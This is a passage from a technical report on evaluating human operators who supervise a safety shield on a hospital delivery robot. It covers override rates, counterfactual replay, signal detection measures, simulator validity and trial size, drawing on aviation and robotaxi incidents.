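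Engineers had set this protection to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between their commands. The car's factory lane-keeping switched off along with the emergency braking. Because engineers made this decision, a trial should not take a switch-off rate from the Tempe case, which doesn't show how often or why ordinary drivers turn off either feature. A driver might, for example, turn off lane-keeping because the steering wheel tugs at roadworks, then forget to turn it back on.

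Michalski and Drozdowski found aircraft operating every day in a TCAS mode that announces nearby traffic but gives no instructions, and others with TCAS out of service. There were relatively few such flights, and the radar data could not show whether crews had chosen the mode deliberately. The compliance figures exclude these flights because the aircraft received no instructions to follow.

The same gap could make a shielded robot look safer than it is. If operators turn the shield off during busy periods, the log will contain fewer interventions and overrides just when collisions are most likely. A trial that lets operators turn the shield off should record how long it stays off, what the robot encounters during that time and whether the operator remembers to turn it back on.

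### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Waymo's robotaxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but they can send a question about an unclear scene to a remote employee. The design depends on the employee seeing the scene correctly and answering while the answer still applies.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The robotaxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan. Another vehicle passed, the agent answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

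The car's software had stopped correctly, but the remote agent's answer led the car to proceed. Other Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses without human input. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Improving the software would reduce the software's errors but would not address the agent's. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the companies' use of remote assistance operators.

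The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The agent may have had a poor picture or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. Calculating an error rate from this one wrong answer would require knowing how many questions agents answered correctly. The preliminary report does not give the time between the question and the answer, so the case provides no evidence about late answers.

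Late answers are still worth testing, because the scene can change after the operator's image is taken. Suppose the delivery robot stops for a reflection and sends the operator a still image. The operator studies it for eight seconds and presses release, which is correct for what the image shows, but by then a child has sat down in front of the robot. The robot then drives towards the child. A trial could compare a still image with live video, and vary both the delay and what other people in the corridor are doing.

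### From cockpits and cars to small robots

The kinds of error in these records are more likely to carry over to small robots than the rates, partly because the robots may intervene much more often. The European data cover more than nine million flight hours and contain 1,256 first advisories, or about one every 7,000 hours. If the delivery robot stops five times an hour, the porter will see 40 stops in an eight-hour shift, which is more than the number of advisories most pilots would see in a career. Advisories are rare enough to surprise pilots, but the porter would see stops so often that pressing release out of habit is the more likely error.

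Training also differs. Airline pilots practise with TCAS, although the *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered the less common advisories only around 30% of the time. A porter might get half an hour's instruction. Porters will not necessarily do worse than pilots, because their task is different and often easier. They can look at a stopped robot for as long as they like, whereas a pilot has a few seconds to start a manoeuvre.

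Unlike pilots and car drivers, a remote operator also does not share the danger with the people they are protecting, and a robot moving at walking pace may look harmless on a screen. This could make operators more willing to release a stop, though none of the five records provides a test of that effect. The Austin case is the closest match to the delivery robot's release button, but it is a single event still under investigation. The Tempe case is the best evidence on inattention, but it involved only one operator.

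None of these records measures whether operators drive more riskily when a shield protects them, for example by speeding up past doorways. The table below includes this behavior because it can cause collisions even if the operator never overrides the shield.

In the table, wrong release after a stop is a form of wrongful override. It has its own row because the operator has time to look and may still decide wrongly. The scenarios use foam dummies or a simulated robot so that mistakes injure nobody. Each scenario also needs a matching version in which the same action is correct or harmless, such as a stop that really was caused by a reflection. Otherwise, an operator who never released the robot would get a perfect score while leaving it stranded.

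| Error | Closest service record | Scenario for the delivery robot | What counts as the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful override | TCAS advisories not followed; F-16 pilots' resistance | The robot has stopped six times for a reflection at one spot. On the seventh pass, a low trolley is there. | The operator presses release while the robot is still braking. |
| Switching off | TCAS set to give no instructions | The robot has an off switch for the shield. A crowded visiting hour causes constant stops, then the corridor empties except for one parked trolley. | The shield is still off when the robot reaches the trolley. |
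| Late takeover | Tempe | After 30 uneventful minutes, a glass door that the sensors miss appears on camera 9 m ahead. At 1.5 m/s, the operator has 5.25 seconds before braking can no longer prevent contact. | The operator brakes later than that or not at all. |
| Wrong release after a stop | Austin | The robot stops for a child-sized dummy at the edge of the camera picture and asks whether the way is clear. Two members of staff walk past before the operator answers. | The operator releases the robot. |
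| Riskier driving under protection | None of the five | A driving operator steers a simulated robot past the same row of doorways with the shield on and with it off, and knows which is which. | The operator drives faster or closer to the doors with the shield on. |

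## Choosing what to measure

An operator who overrides the shield may be making a dangerous mistake, or may be freeing a robot that stopped because it mistook a reflection for an obstacle. The log records the same button press in both cases. Evaluators must therefore label each shield intervention as justified or unnecessary before they can score the operator's response. The label depends on what the robot would have done if the shield had let the command through.

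Engineers who test emergency braking in cars have the same problem. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) identifies three meanings of a "required" intervention in the literature. Some researchers count braking as required if the driver would expect it, some if a measure of risk is high enough, and some only if a collision would otherwise have happened. Like the third meaning, the definition of a justified intervention used here depends on what would have happened without the intervention. If a visitor steps in front of the delivery robot but would have stepped back in time, the stop counts as unnecessary, even though no operator could have known that.

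Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, separates needless alerts caused by sensor error from those caused by a hazard that goes away. The cause is worth recording next to the label, because a porter can learn to recognise alerts triggered by reflections but not to foresee that a visitor will step back.

### Replaying an intervention

In a simulated trial, the evaluator can run the same moment more than once. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs one scripted driving scene three times, changing only the car's action and the triggering event. A physical trial has only one outcome, so the evaluator has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

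For the delivery robot, the log must record the robot's position and speed, the positions of people and objects, the operator's raw command and the command that reached the motors. After the trial, the evaluator loads the state from just before the intervention into a simulator, switches off the simulated shield and supplies the operator's original command. The intervention was justified if the simulated robot then breaks the safety requirement, and unnecessary if it doesn't.

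The original command covers only the moment before the intervention. After that, the operator is reacting to the braking, so the log no longer records what they would have done without it. Suppose a driving operator is holding the robot at 1.5 m/s and the correcting shield starts to slow it 1.875 m from a trolley. The robot needs 1.125 m to stop, so the operator could have travelled another 0.75 m, or half a second, before braking fully. The intervention was unnecessary if they would have braked fully 0.4 seconds later, but justified if they would have waited 0.6 seconds.

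Betschinske and Peters handle this by assuming that the driver keeps to the observed path at constant acceleration, as an inattentive driver might. They also require that any labelling error be a justified intervention labelled unnecessary, never the reverse. This is a cautious choice for evaluating the braking system, because the errors make it look worse. It is too lenient for evaluating the operator, who gets credit for a correct override after cancelling a justified intervention that was mislabelled.

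An operator trial would do better to replay each intervention with a range of plausible reaction times and mark it as uncertain if the outcome changes. Suppose 40 interventions are clearly justified and 10 are uncertain, and operators override 2 of the 40 and 4 of the 10. The wrongful override rate is 2/40 = 5% if all the uncertain interventions were unnecessary and 6/50 = 12% if they were all justified. The evaluator should report both figures.

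Replay is easier when the robot drives itself, because its own software can supply the missing commands. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo does this after a safety driver takes over. Engineers give the driving software the car's recorded motion and sensor data from before the takeover, then simulate what the software would have done next. They use the version that was running at the time, since a newer one may already have learned from the event.

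Other people's recorded movements are harder to reuse, because they were responses to what really happened. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In a replay without the takeover, the car slows and the recorded car behind runs into it. Waymo therefore checks whether the paths overlap and, if they do, replaces the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model gives only one response per situation, although real people's responses vary.

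More than 99.9% of Waymo's takeovers led to no simulated contact. This does not mean those takeovers were mistakes, because only a tiny fraction of all takeovers were for safety reasons and Waymo wanted its drivers to be cautious.

Replay can also repeat the robot's own mistakes. If the log lists a reflection as an obstacle, the simulated robot will "hit" the reflection and the evaluator will label the stop justified. Obstacle positions should therefore come from a separate source, such as cameras on the corridor ceiling. Betschinske and Peters point out that human judges may also approve of braking for a nonexistent object when the scene looks dangerous for some other reason.

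Even a simulator may not return to exactly the same state. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated drives rerun with different actions, includes an audit that measures and filters out mismatches between runs, but the remaining comparisons are approximate. A useful check is to first replay each intervention with the shield on. If that replay does not reproduce what the robot actually did, a replay with the shield off is weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

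Expert judgement may still help with cases that replay can't settle, but experts disagree most on those cases. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report that people labelling braking events for the carmaker Li Auto had different tolerances for risk, which made the labels unreliable near the point where the car should brake. If a trial uses judges, at least two should label each event without seeing what the operator did.

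### Four outcomes and two rates

Crossing the label with the operator's response gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Justified intervention | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| Unnecessary intervention | Needless acceptance | Correct override |

The wrongful override rate is the number of wrongful overrides divided by the number of justified interventions. The correct override rate is the number of correct overrides divided by the number of unnecessary interventions. Dividing by the total number of overrides instead would give the share of overrides that were wrongful or correct, which changes with the mix of justified and unnecessary interventions in the trial.

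A latched stop can be justified at first and become unnecessary while the robot waits. If a child sits down in front of the robot and leaves after ten seconds, releasing the stop after five seconds is wrongful, but releasing it after fifteen is correct. The evaluator should therefore replay from both the stop and the release.

The two rates together show whether operators can tell the two kinds of intervention apart or simply press the button a lot. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, turns them into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of bias, c:

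d′ = z(correct override rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

c = −½ [z(correct override rate) + z(wrongful override rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A d′ of zero means the operator overrides justified and unnecessary interventions equally often. The operator leans towards accepting interventions when c is positive and towards overriding them when c is negative. Suppose two porters each face 50 justified and 50 unnecessary stops.

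| | Correct overrides | Wrongful overrides | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2.25 | 0.28 |
| Porter B | 47 of 50 (94%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 2.26 | −0.42 |

For Porter A, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.41) = 2.25. The porters are about equally good at telling the stops apart, but B is much more willing to press release. A clearer camera picture might raise d′ for both porters. B may mainly need different instructions or less pressure to deliver on time.

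For the safety case, though, the wrongful override rate matters more than d′. It is the o in the collision formula, and B's rate is three times A's, although their sensitivity is equal. Estimates of d′ are also unstable when wrongful overrides are rare. A rate of zero has no finite z, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction and 50 justified stops, one wrongful override instead of none lowers d′ by 0.44.

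### Why most interventions may be needless

The porters in this example saw equal numbers of justified and unnecessary stops, but a hospital corridor is unlikely to provide such an even mix. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 encounters are hazards, and that the shield catches 99% of them and intervenes needlessly in 5% of the rest:

justified interventions = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

unnecessary interventions = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

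share justified = 9.9 / (9.9 + 49.5) = 9.9 / 59.4 ≈ 17%

The shield is right in 95% of safe encounters, yet five in six of its interventions are needless because safe encounters outnumber hazards 99 to 1. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most times it sounds.

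A simulation with many staged hazards can hide this. In the crossing tests of *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), the system commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and in 799 of 71,497 trials that needed no braking, so 97% of its commands were justified. At the corridor's rate of 10 hazards per 1,000 encounters, the same braking rates would give about 7.6 justified interventions and 11.1 unnecessary ones, so only 41% would be justified. The study's other tests, with a braking car ahead, had only 18 trials that needed no braking. The system braked in four of them, but with so few trials the true rate of unnecessary braking could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%.

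For the porter, a 17% share means that most stops only cause a delay. The chance that the first ten stops are all needless is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, so roughly one new porter in six would see ten false alarms before a real hazard. Such a porter might well start to release the robot without looking, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

The justified stops may do little to correct the habit. Like the F-16 recoveries, they can seem needless because they worked. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, call alerts "perceived incorrect" when operators believe they were mistakes, whether or not they were. They suggest that operators lose confidence in a system they initially trusted because these alerts accumulate.

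Base rates also make the percentage of correct decisions a poor measure. On the corridor's mix of stops, a porter who released every stop would be right 83% of the time, and Porter B would be right 91% of the time. Porter A, who is careful and discriminates well between the two kinds of stop, would have the lowest score of the three, at 82%.

Releasing every stop without looking is still a bad policy. If a porter knows only that one stop in six is justified, it makes sense only if a collision is less than five times as bad as a needless wait. Hitting a child is far worse than that, so the porter should check every time.

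Designers can raise the share of interventions that are justified more by cutting needless ones than by catching more hazards. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% leaves the justified share at 17%, while cutting needless interventions from 5% to 1% of safe encounters raises it to 50%. Some systems may do much better. Wang and colleagues report more than 100 correct activations for every false one over a billion kilometres of driving with their emergency brake, though this is the company's own figure and depends on how it classified doubtful cases. To match that ratio, the delivery robot would have to intervene needlessly in only about one safe encounter in 10,000.

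Needless stops may be hard to limit in a shield that judges commands by whether its fallback would still work, since designers of such systems lose direct control over false alarms, as Winder and Kuchar note. A less cautious setting would reduce needless stops but might allow more collisions. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, plots this trade-off as a curve, using a model that includes the human response. An operator trial tests only one setting, so its override rates may not hold if the setting later changes.

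### Measures of behaviour

Override rates leave out what the shield does to an operator's commands between button presses. Oh and colleagues measured this in their racing trial with the size of the input modification:

IM(t) = ‖u_human(t) − u_out(t)‖

Here u_human is the driver's command, u_out is the command after the shield has acted, and the bars denote the straight-line distance between the two. Suppose a joystick command is 1.0 forward and 0.2 left, and the shield changes it to 0.4 forward and 0.6 right. The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, so the modification is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. The forward and sideways commands need comparable scales, or one will dominate the result.

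Evaluators need to measure both the average modification and the share of time under intervention. Suppose an operator commands a steady 1.5 m/s on a one-minute trip and the shield has to stop the robot. A switching shield might brake at 1 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, and a correcting shield at 0.25 m/s² for 6 seconds. Averaged over the minute, the modification is 0.025 m/s² in both cases. The switching shield is active for 2.5% of the trip, compared with 10% for the correcting shield, but it brakes four times as hard.

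Takeover time runs from when the operator can first see a hazard until they give a command that would avoid it. Merely touching the stick should not count. Average takeover time can mislead because some people never respond. If 15 of 20 operators brake after an average of 3 seconds and the other five do nothing, the average describes only the 15 who braked. The share of operators who acted in time is a better measure. For the glass door in the earlier scenario, that means within 5.25 seconds.

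Recovery time is the time from when the robot stops until it is moving towards its destination again. A short recovery is good after a needless stop, but after a justified one it may mean that the operator released the robot too soon, so the evaluator should report recovery times for needless and justified stops separately.

Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. To explore this, Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, had four people drive a robot around a university building with a joystick while answering arithmetic questions on the same screen. Each person drove once with ordinary steering and once with sonar-assisted steering. At a given level of driving performance, the steering system that leaves more time for arithmetic has the higher neglect tolerance.

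Any measure of a shielded robot's performance has to include deliveries as well as safety. If the delivery robot stops five times an hour, it runs for an average of 12 minutes before it needs help. If five in six of those stops are unnecessary, removing them would extend the average to 72 minutes.

The remaining behavioural measure is performance after the shield is removed, which can reveal over-reliance. Oh and colleagues had participants drive without a shield, then with their assigned shield or none, then without one again. The group that never had a shield is needed for comparison because people also improve with practice. Suppose drivers who had a shield go from 10 collisions an hour before using it to 8 afterwards, while drivers who never had one go from 10 to 5. The shielded drivers have improved, but they seem to have learned less than they would have without the shield.

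An evaluator can test operators' driving skill by telling them that the shield is off, or test whether they were still paying attention by switching it off without warning. Evaluators should run the unannounced test only in simulation or with foam obstacles.

### Asking operators what they know and feel

Behaviour does not always show why an operator made a mistake. A porter who releases the robot towards a child may not have seen the child, or may have expected the robot to stop again. An evaluator can use freeze probes to investigate situation awareness. The simulation stops at an unexpected moment, the screen goes blank and the operator answers questions about the scene. For the delivery robot, these could cover what is in front of it (perception), why it stopped (understanding) and what would happen if the operator released it now (projection).

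Freeze probes partly test memory. An operator who would glance at the camera again may fail a question about something they could have checked in half a second. The questions can also teach people what to watch for, so a porter who has just answered one about the floor may look at the floor for the rest of the session. If the evaluator freezes the simulation only after stops, participants will start to prepare for questions whenever the robot stops. Random timing helps, as does a comparison group that never gets the probes. The method is difficult to use with a physical robot, since the people in the corridor will keep moving.

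The NASA Task Load Index measures workload by asking people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration after a task. The original method weights the six ratings by how much each contributed to the workload, but many researchers use an unweighted average. For example, ratings of 70, 10, 60, 40, 55 and 65 out of 100 average to a score of 50. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means a bad result, and participants sometimes read it backwards.

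A single workload score can hide short periods of overload. A shift with 28 quiet minutes and two frantic ones may get the same score as 30 moderately busy minutes, although wrongful overrides may be much more likely in the frantic two. A low score can also indicate a problem, because an operator with nothing to do may stop watching. A secondary task like Crandall's arithmetic can show how workload changes during the session, but it also adds to that workload.

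Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about the system. Oh and colleagues wrote their own, which paired a positive statement about trusting the AI assistant to keep the driver safe with a negative one about feeling uneasy. Answers were on a five-point scale. They subtracted the second answer from 6 and averaged the result with the first, so that someone who agreed equally with both statements would score in the middle. These scores can show which of two shields people prefer, or whether their opinion changed over a week.

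*Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as willingness to rely on a system because one expects it to behave as it should, and trustworthiness as the assurance that it will. A trust score therefore provides no evidence that the shield works. In the racing trial, even the drivers without a filter rated how much they trusted the assistant, because everyone had heard that they might receive one.

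Trust also depends on the task. Louca and colleagues interviewed 13 expert operators of remote machinery, including people who dismantle nuclear plants with robot arms. The nuclear operators were comfortable with preprogrammed movements through empty space but wanted full control when the arm touched something. A single trust score would average these attitudes. In every field except surgery, the operators' top requirement for trust was a thorough engineering understanding of what the system could and couldn't do. This suggests also asking porters a factual question, such as whether the robot can detect a glass door. A porter who trusts the shield completely but answers incorrectly is a greater concern than one who is only enthusiastic about it.

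Stated trust can't replace observed reliance because people act for other reasons too. A porter may trust the shield and still override every stop because a ward is waiting for medicine. Another may distrust it but accept every stop because the hospital forbids overrides. A single score also combines obeying the shield when it intervenes with relying on it to notice hazards when it doesn't. Needless stops may make operators less likely to obey, which the evaluator can observe through override rates. Missed hazards may make them watch more closely themselves, which the evaluator can observe through how often they check the camera when nothing is happening and whether they catch hazards that the shield misses.

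The table matches each measure to the question it can help answer. Measures labeled "safety" help assess whether somebody could get hurt, and those labeled "acceptance" help assess whether operators will tolerate the shield and get their work done.

| Question | Measure | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators cancel interventions they need? | Wrongful override rate | Safety |
| Can they tell justified interventions from needless ones? | d′ and c | Safety |
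| How often is the shield right to intervene? | Share of interventions justified on replay | Both |
| How much does the shield interfere with driving? | Size of input modification; share of time under intervention | Acceptance |
| Do operators catch hazards that the shield misses? | Share who act in time; takeover time | Safety |
| How much do stops hold up the work? | Recovery time; neglect tolerance | Acceptance |
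| Can operators manage without the shield? | Performance after removal | Safety |
| Do they understand what is happening? | Freeze probes | Safety |
| How demanding is the job? | NASA Task Load Index | Both |
| Are they willing to rely on the shield? | Trust questionnaire | Acceptance |

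## Designing the trial and deciding its size

Researchers usually have to choose the trial's setting first, because it limits which mistakes they can safely provoke. The setting also affects how much confidence a result deserves, so an override rate of 5% among students steering a simulated robot for 20 minutes should be trusted to a different degree than the same rate among porters supervising a real one on a night shift.

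### Simulated robot, laboratory robot or hospital corridor

The cheapest option is to have a real operator work with a simulated robot. This keeps the safety and repeatability of simulation, and researchers can start before anyone has built the robot. *Exploring Human-robot Interaction by Simulating Robots* (2022) puts the cost of buying and mounting a real robot for a study at thousands of euros, excluding transport.

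A laboratory robot adds real brakes, camera noise and wireless delays. Operators get through fewer encounters in an hour because somebody has to reset the scene each time, and foam dummies have to stand in for people. In a supervised field trial, the robot makes real deliveries with an attendant walking beside it. This adds a ward waiting for its medicine and long, uneventful hours. However, researchers can't stage a shield miss among patients, so they have to wait for hazards to arise.

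Simulator results may be valid for some purposes but not others. Researchers who study driving simulators say a simulator has absolute validity if an effect is the same size in the simulator as on the road, and relative validity if the effect has the same direction or relative size. Relative validity is enough to show that operators override one shield less often than another. A safety case that uses a simulated wrongful override rate in the collision formula needs absolute validity, which is harder to establish.

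Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 in a Tesla on English motorways to take back control from the automation when prompted. They took a median of 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The controls may explain part of the gap, since the simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The road group had also taken extra driver training.

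Eriksson and colleagues report strong correlations between the two settings and conclude that relative validity is high. But they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and any two lists sorted this way will correlate positively. The medians are better evidence, and they count against absolute validity. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 comparisons of simulated and on-road driving. About half found absolute or relative validity and a third did not, and the simulator's realism did not straightforwardly predict which comparisons would find validity.

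Comparisons with robots look more encouraging, but they are small. *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) found no difference in trust or engagement whether people met a museum service robot in person, in virtual reality or on a screen. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich, 2024) found that 29 people made consistent assembly decisions with a real robot and with a browser simulation of it. But *Feel the Presence* (2026) describes an experiment on keeping a tour guide's secrets that was repeated virtually, with results that contradicted the original.

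*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compares real and virtual settings using the task closest to a supervising operator's job. Fourteen people guarded computer servers on a campus with the help of patrol robots, and another 14 did the same in a virtual copy. Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. However, with groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate one. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while people in the virtual copy tended to patrol.

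Nobody in these robot studies had to decide whether to release a stopped robot towards another person. The evidence on whether people take the same risks in simulation as in real life is mixed. *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity* cites one study in which pedestrians accepted similar gaps in traffic in virtual reality and on real streets, and another in which they took more risks when crossing in virtual reality. A remote operator watches a screen whether the robot is real or simulated, so a good simulator can come close to the real view, although the operator still knows that a simulated child isn't real.

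A reasonable plan is to run the main comparison on a simulated robot, then repeat some of the same stops on a laboratory robot with different operators from the same pool. If the wrongful override rate is 5% in simulation and 12% in the laboratory, the simulated figure should not go into the safety case, although the simulated ranking of two shields may still hold.

### What to compare the shield with

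Tests for riskier driving and loss of skill need a comparison group with no shield. This group can provide speeds, collisions and workload ratings, but not an override rate, because it has no interventions to override.

Comparing two shields avoids that difficulty, but the shields will usually stop the robot at different moments, so operators may override one less often only because its stops are easier to judge. Oh and colleagues reduced this problem in their racing trial by giving both filters the same learned estimate of danger, so that only the manner of intervening differed. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested no assistance, assistance without a safety barrier, and assistance with one, which helps to separate the effect of the barrier from the effect of assistance itself. Its participants split between those who liked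 having no assistance and those who liked the barrier version, which an average rating would have hidden.

The easiest comparison to interpret is between the same shield with and without an explanation. One group sees "Stopped" and the other sees "Stopped: low object, 0.6 m ahead". Both groups face the same planned stops, so a difference in overrides most likely comes from the message. The explanations have to be wrong as often as they would be in service, because a trial with perfect explanations would make the design look better than it is. For example, a shield that mistakes a reflection for an obstacle will also describe the reflection as an obstacle.

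### Who should take part

If the override rate will be used in a safety case, the participants should be porters who will do the job, given the same half-hour of instruction they will get in practice. Students are good enough for finding design problems such as a badly placed release button.

Researchers often define an operator's experience as practice with the controls. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), all 16 participants were male students, and the experienced ones had recorded at least 50 runs with a remotely operated robot. A student with that much practice may steer better than a hospital porter but know much less about who sits on hospital floors.

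Professional training can greatly shorten response times. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's figure of 0.84 seconds for its test drivers to respond to failures, compared with an average of 2.96 seconds in published studies of highly automated cars. The situations differed, so training may explain only part of the gap. Experience does not prevent inattention, however. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices.

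The porters who volunteer first may be those who like robots. Inviting whole shifts, and reporting how many people declined, gives a fairer picture.

### Planned false stops and planned misses

A seeded event is an unnecessary intervention, a hazard or a shield miss that researchers plan in advance. Trials need seeded events because natural ones are too rare. If the delivery robot stops five times an hour and one stop in six is justified, a porter needs 12 hours to face ten justified stops. At the rates used earlier, five stops an hour corresponds to about 84 encounters an hour, and the shield would miss only one hazard every 120 hours, or once in 15 eight-hour shifts.

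Researchers can easily produce a planned unnecessary stop in simulation by making the robot brake for a reflection on the floor. For a planned miss, they make the shield ignore a chosen object, such as a glass door.

The mix of justified and needless stops matters as much as their number. If researchers fitted ten of each into an hour, porters would soon learn that stops are often worth checking. Keeping the natural mix requires 50 needless stops alongside the ten justified ones. At 20 stops an hour, this would take three hours, which two sessions could cover. That pace is still four times the natural one, so a smaller group could work at five stops an hour to check whether the override rate changes.

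Planned misses change behaviour even faster. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of extremely reliable systems underestimate the chance of an error. A porter who meets three misses in an hour will watch for a fourth, so the trial will record vigilance that wouldn't exist on the ward. It is safer to give each person one miss, after a long uneventful stretch and without hinting at when it will come. If the design includes more misses, the analysis should report the first one separately.

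When each operator faces one miss, the trial records one yes-or-no result per person for whether they acted in time. If 21 of 30 do, the share is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 83%.

Many takeover experiments space events much closer together. Eriksson and colleagues issued a request every 30 to 45 seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* used a series of 15-second drives. *PADA-AD Test* describes an earlier method in which the screen stays black during automated driving and comes on at the takeover request, so that all drivers start equally unaware of the traffic. These methods measure how well people respond when they expect to be needed, but they provide little evidence about whether a porter would be looking at the screen.

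### Practice, order and belief

Operators improve quickly at first, so practice should come before any scored stop. A fixed ten minutes will not suit everyone, so it may be better to continue until the operator has driven the route twice without help, released one false stop and correctly held one real stop. Practice should not include a planned miss.

If each person tries several versions of the system, the order of the versions can affect the result. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) had every participant drive manually first, then randomised the order of two assisted versions. Starting with manual driving gave participants a basis for judging the assistance, but any improvement from practice counts in favour of the assistance.

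Counterbalancing means giving participants the conditions in different orders. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) did this for four conditions with a Williams square. One such square uses the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so each condition appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once.

Varying the order of conditions spreads carry-over between them but doesn't remove it. A porter who has spent an hour with a shield that stops the robot for every reflection may keep pressing release out of habit after switching to a better shield. Starting with the better shield may have no matching effect, in which case the carry-over from the two orders won't cancel out. Testing each shield with a separate group avoids the problem but needs more people. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), which compared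 ways for a robot to take over from its operator, put 10 people in each of three groups.

Belief in the shield can also affect people. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports experiments with 369 and 100 people, in which some believed that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles, although no AI was involved. Those people expected to do better, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. Warnings may not help much. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants kept high expectations even when researchers told them that the AI would make them perform worse.

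A sham-assistance group controls for the effect of expecting help from a shield. Its members hear the same description of the shield as everyone else but operate without one, as in the racing trial. The method suits a correcting shield whose nudges are hard to notice. Operators of a delivery robot that never stops for a trolley would soon guess that it had no shield, so researchers should ask participants at the end whether they thought one was running.

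The final session, run without the shield to test for over-reliance, should match the first unshielded session in length and route. Oh and colleagues used five minutes before the filter or sham, ten minutes with it, and five minutes after. Ten minutes may change how someone takes a corner, but it is probably too short for a skill to fade. A hospital would learn more by repeating the final session after several weeks of work.

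### Protecting participants and bystanders

An ethics committee should review the trial in any of the three settings. In Eriksson and colleagues' motorway trial, a qualified safety driver sat in the passenger seat, ready to prompt the driver or press an emergency stop. The attendant beside a delivery robot can do the same job. The log must record the operator's release separately from the attendant's stop, so that the attendant's quick reactions are not mistaken for the operator's good judgement.

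Announcing a planned miss would spoil it, but the consent form can warn that the shield may fail. A debriefing can then explain that the failure was deliberate and that the sham group had no shield. An operator who has just driven into a simulated child should hear this immediately. Managers should not see individual scores, because porters who fear for their jobs will behave differently. Headsets can cause cybersickness, and two of the 32 operators in *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* had to sit down because of it.

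### How many people

If operators face 300 justified interventions and override none, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the wrongful override rate at about 3/300, or 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects. In a robot trial, a log that records only presses of the release button could show no overrides even if operators overrode interventions by edging the robot round an obstacle.

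The calculation assumes 300 independent interventions, as if 300 people had faced one each. If 30 people face ten each, a porter who releases one stop hastily will probably do the same with others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' responses to 1 if they are identical. With m interventions per person and ρ = 0.2:

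design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8

effective number = 300 / 2.8 ≈ 107

upper limit ≈ 3 / 107 ≈ 2.8%

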